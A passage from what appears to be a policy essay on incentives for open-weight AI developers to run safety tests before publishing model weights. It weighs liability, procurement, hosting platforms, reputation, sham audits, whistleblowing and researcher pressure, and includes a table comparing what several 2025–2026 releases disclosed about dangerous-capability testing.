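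Lawsuits could make firms consider harm to outsiders that they would otherwise ignore. From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised product liability rules will let people claim compensation for injury or damage caused by defective software. The rules exclude free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which would protect a volunteer group but probably not a company that publishes weights to sell cloud services. In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A separate House draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports.

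Liability works less well for open weights than for closed models. A victim of hacking would have to find out which model the attacker used, and the developer would blame whoever removed the safeguards. A startup also cannot pay damages that exceed its total assets, so the threat of larger damages has no further effect on it. Compulsory insurance might help, because the insurer would want to see test results before setting a price.

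Customers can demand evidence of safety without waiting for a court. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) encouraged open weights and proposed that the government buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of ideological bias. Officials could use the same purchasing power to require evidence about hacking and biological risk. Banks and hospitals could put similar terms in their contracts. However, a customer mostly cares whether a model is safe for its own use, and a model that is reliable in a hospital can still be very useful to criminals.

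Hosts have more influence over open-weight labs. Moonshot and Meta both require large hosts to negotiate agreements, so both labs expect income from hosts. If the big cloud companies refused to list a model without test results, its developer would lose part of the adoption and revenue that made publishing worthwhile. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. Large hosts seem a plausible one. A host that required test results alone would mostly send customers to its competitors, so the requirement would need to come from several large hosts or from a law.

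Reputation is a weaker incentive. OpenAI could hardly deny responsibility for the break-in at Hugging Face, but when a criminal uses downloaded weights, the developer may never hear about it. A notorious attack would also damage trust in every open-weight lab, even the careful ones, so a careless lab would bear only part of the harm to reputation it caused.

### What open-weight developers report about testing

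If legal exposure drives testing, developers should have documented more of it once the EU could fine them.

| Weights published | What outsiders could read about dangerous abilities | EU duties at the time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | The lab's safety assessment, eight months later | None yet |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Tests of versions that OpenAI had fine-tuned for misuse | In force for three days, not enforceable |
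| Inkling, July 2026 | Tests of fine-tuned versions, and testing by four outside organisations | In force, not enforceable |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Hacking tests by the British and American governments | Enforceable six days later |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | A description of safeguards, but no results from the safety evaluations | Enforceable |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Some results, with the full report promised for later | Enforceable |

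The dates do not fit the legal explanation well. OpenAI and Thinking Machines ran the most demanding tests before anyone could fine them, and Z.ai reported less after enforcement began. Research culture fits better, given Mira Murati's past at OpenAI. But both companies also sell to American businesses that may ask about safety, so customers could also explain the pattern. Z.ai's delay for security testing came less than two weeks after enforcement began, though the company attributed it to its model's unexpected hacking ability.

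Published documents are also a poor measure of legal compliance. Under the code, firms are expected to give the AI Office a detailed report and to publish only a summary, where one is needed, so Z.ai might have sent the office everything it left out of its model card.

Chae and colleagues' finding that the developer's identity predicts how much a model card covers doesn't settle the matter either, because developers differ in their lawyers and customers as well as their culture. A better study would score many releases on whether the developer fine-tuned the model for misuse, whether outsiders tested it, whether the developer said beforehand which result would stop the release, and whether it published the results before the weights. The researchers would then compare models from the same lab just above and just below the law's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Because the lab's culture would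 be the same on both sides, a jump in testing at the threshold would suggest that the law caused it. The researchers would also have to check whether labs were deliberately keeping models just below the threshold.

Researchers could measure the influence of customers by looking at labs that won their first large contract with a bank or government. They could measure the influence of culture by following labs that hired a new head of safety while their markets stayed the same. The AI Office will have the best data, because it can see tests that developers never publish.

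### Objections to changing incentives

Critics say that safety rules favour large firms. In the example, tests cost the small lab 4% of its annual revenue and the large firm 0.01%. Large firms also have more influence over the rules. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the American framework, although an official said that "many more" companies were taking part in later discussions. OpenAI has also asked Congress for compulsory testing and evaluation before deployment, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026).

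The American framework has the opposite bias, since its exemption for open weights may help firms trying to catch up, as Fortune (2026) noted. Exempting small labs is a poor answer, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when it comes from a startup. It would be fairer to base the duty on what a model can do, and to pay for small labs' tests with public money or an industry levy.

Another objection is that strict rules will push releases to other countries. When Meta published Llama 4 in April 2025, its terms denied people and companies based in the EU the legal right to use it, but anyone there who wanted to misuse the model could still find a copy. A lab that earns nothing in Europe also has little reason to follow EU rules.

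Most commercial labs want European customers, and a lab that tests a model for Europe has tested it for everyone. This reasoning applies to firms like Meta but not to a lab with no business in Europe. An international agreement would help with such labs. Uuk reports that the EU supports a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety, but that the US government opposes international regulation.

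The most serious problem is that a company can test for show, by choosing easy tests, hiring an agreeable auditor and publishing a long report that could never have stopped the release. Under the White House accord, companies hire their own auditors. Meta's plan to have its board approve release criteria raises similar doubts. Frazier (2026) recalls in *Manifesto Destiny* that Facebook once let users vote on some of its policies but later stopped.

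Regulators can make sham testing harder by choosing the auditor, paying auditors from a common fund, repeating some of the tests, and requiring companies to commit in advance to which results would delay or cancel the release. These measures would cost more than reading a company's report, and 36 people could not carry them out for many models. But even a weak test leaves a record that a court or journalist can later compare with what happened.

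### Measures that work under either explanation

Some measures would help whether norms or strategy drives release, so their supporters can adopt them without settling the argument.

Cheap shared evaluations are the clearest example. If a public institute maintains the tests and supplies the computers, a profit-seeking lab spends less on testing, and a researcher who already thinks testing is right no longer needs to persuade anyone to pay for it. AISI and CAISI published their tests of Kimi K3 before its weights came out, so governments can test a model before its release. Testing fine-tuned versions is harder because it takes more work and produces dangerous models that the testers must protect. Executive Order 14409 lets officials share classified assessments with developers, and officials could offer these assessments to open-weight labs too.

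Hosting platforms would also influence both kinds of lab if they asked uploaders for test results. Researchers would probably get used to the question, as they did to model cards. For firms, the answer would affect how widely their models were adopted, especially if large hosts declined models whose developers left the answer blank. Uploaders of small hobby models should only have to give a one-word answer.

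Early access for defenders also appeals to both kinds of lab. The executive order sets up a clearinghouse where companies and officials coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute fixes. If it works quickly, a short delay before publishing weights will prevent more attacks, which gives cautious researchers a better argument for waiting. A firm that offers early access gains goodwill and possibly customers, as Z.ai did among security companies.

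### How researchers still matter

Executives who follow the firm's interest still need staff, so researchers can make untested releases more expensive, most directly if good candidates refuse to join labs that publish without testing. Openness has hiring value for the same reason when candidates prefer it. In the example, testing costs the small lab about €14 million more than the penalties it avoids, so losing just two researchers worth €7 million a year each would offset the savings from skipping the tests. For this pressure to work, candidates would have to ask about testing before accepting the job and be willing to turn it down.

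Some labs let an internal safety group advise on a release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A veto would give the group more power, but executives who grant one can usually take it back. They might keep it if withdrawing it would be expensive, for instance if customers' contracts or an insurance policy required the group's signature. The group's researchers would then have power because of the firm's commercial commitments, even if the chief executive didn't share their norms.

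Whistleblowers can raise a lab's chance of getting caught. The AI Office now has a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers, and California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks. In the example, the small lab skipped its tests when it had a 5% chance of getting caught but would run them at 25%. A few employees willing to report a skipped test could raise the chance that much without any increase in fines. With open weights, they would have to report it before the release, while the AI Office could still act.
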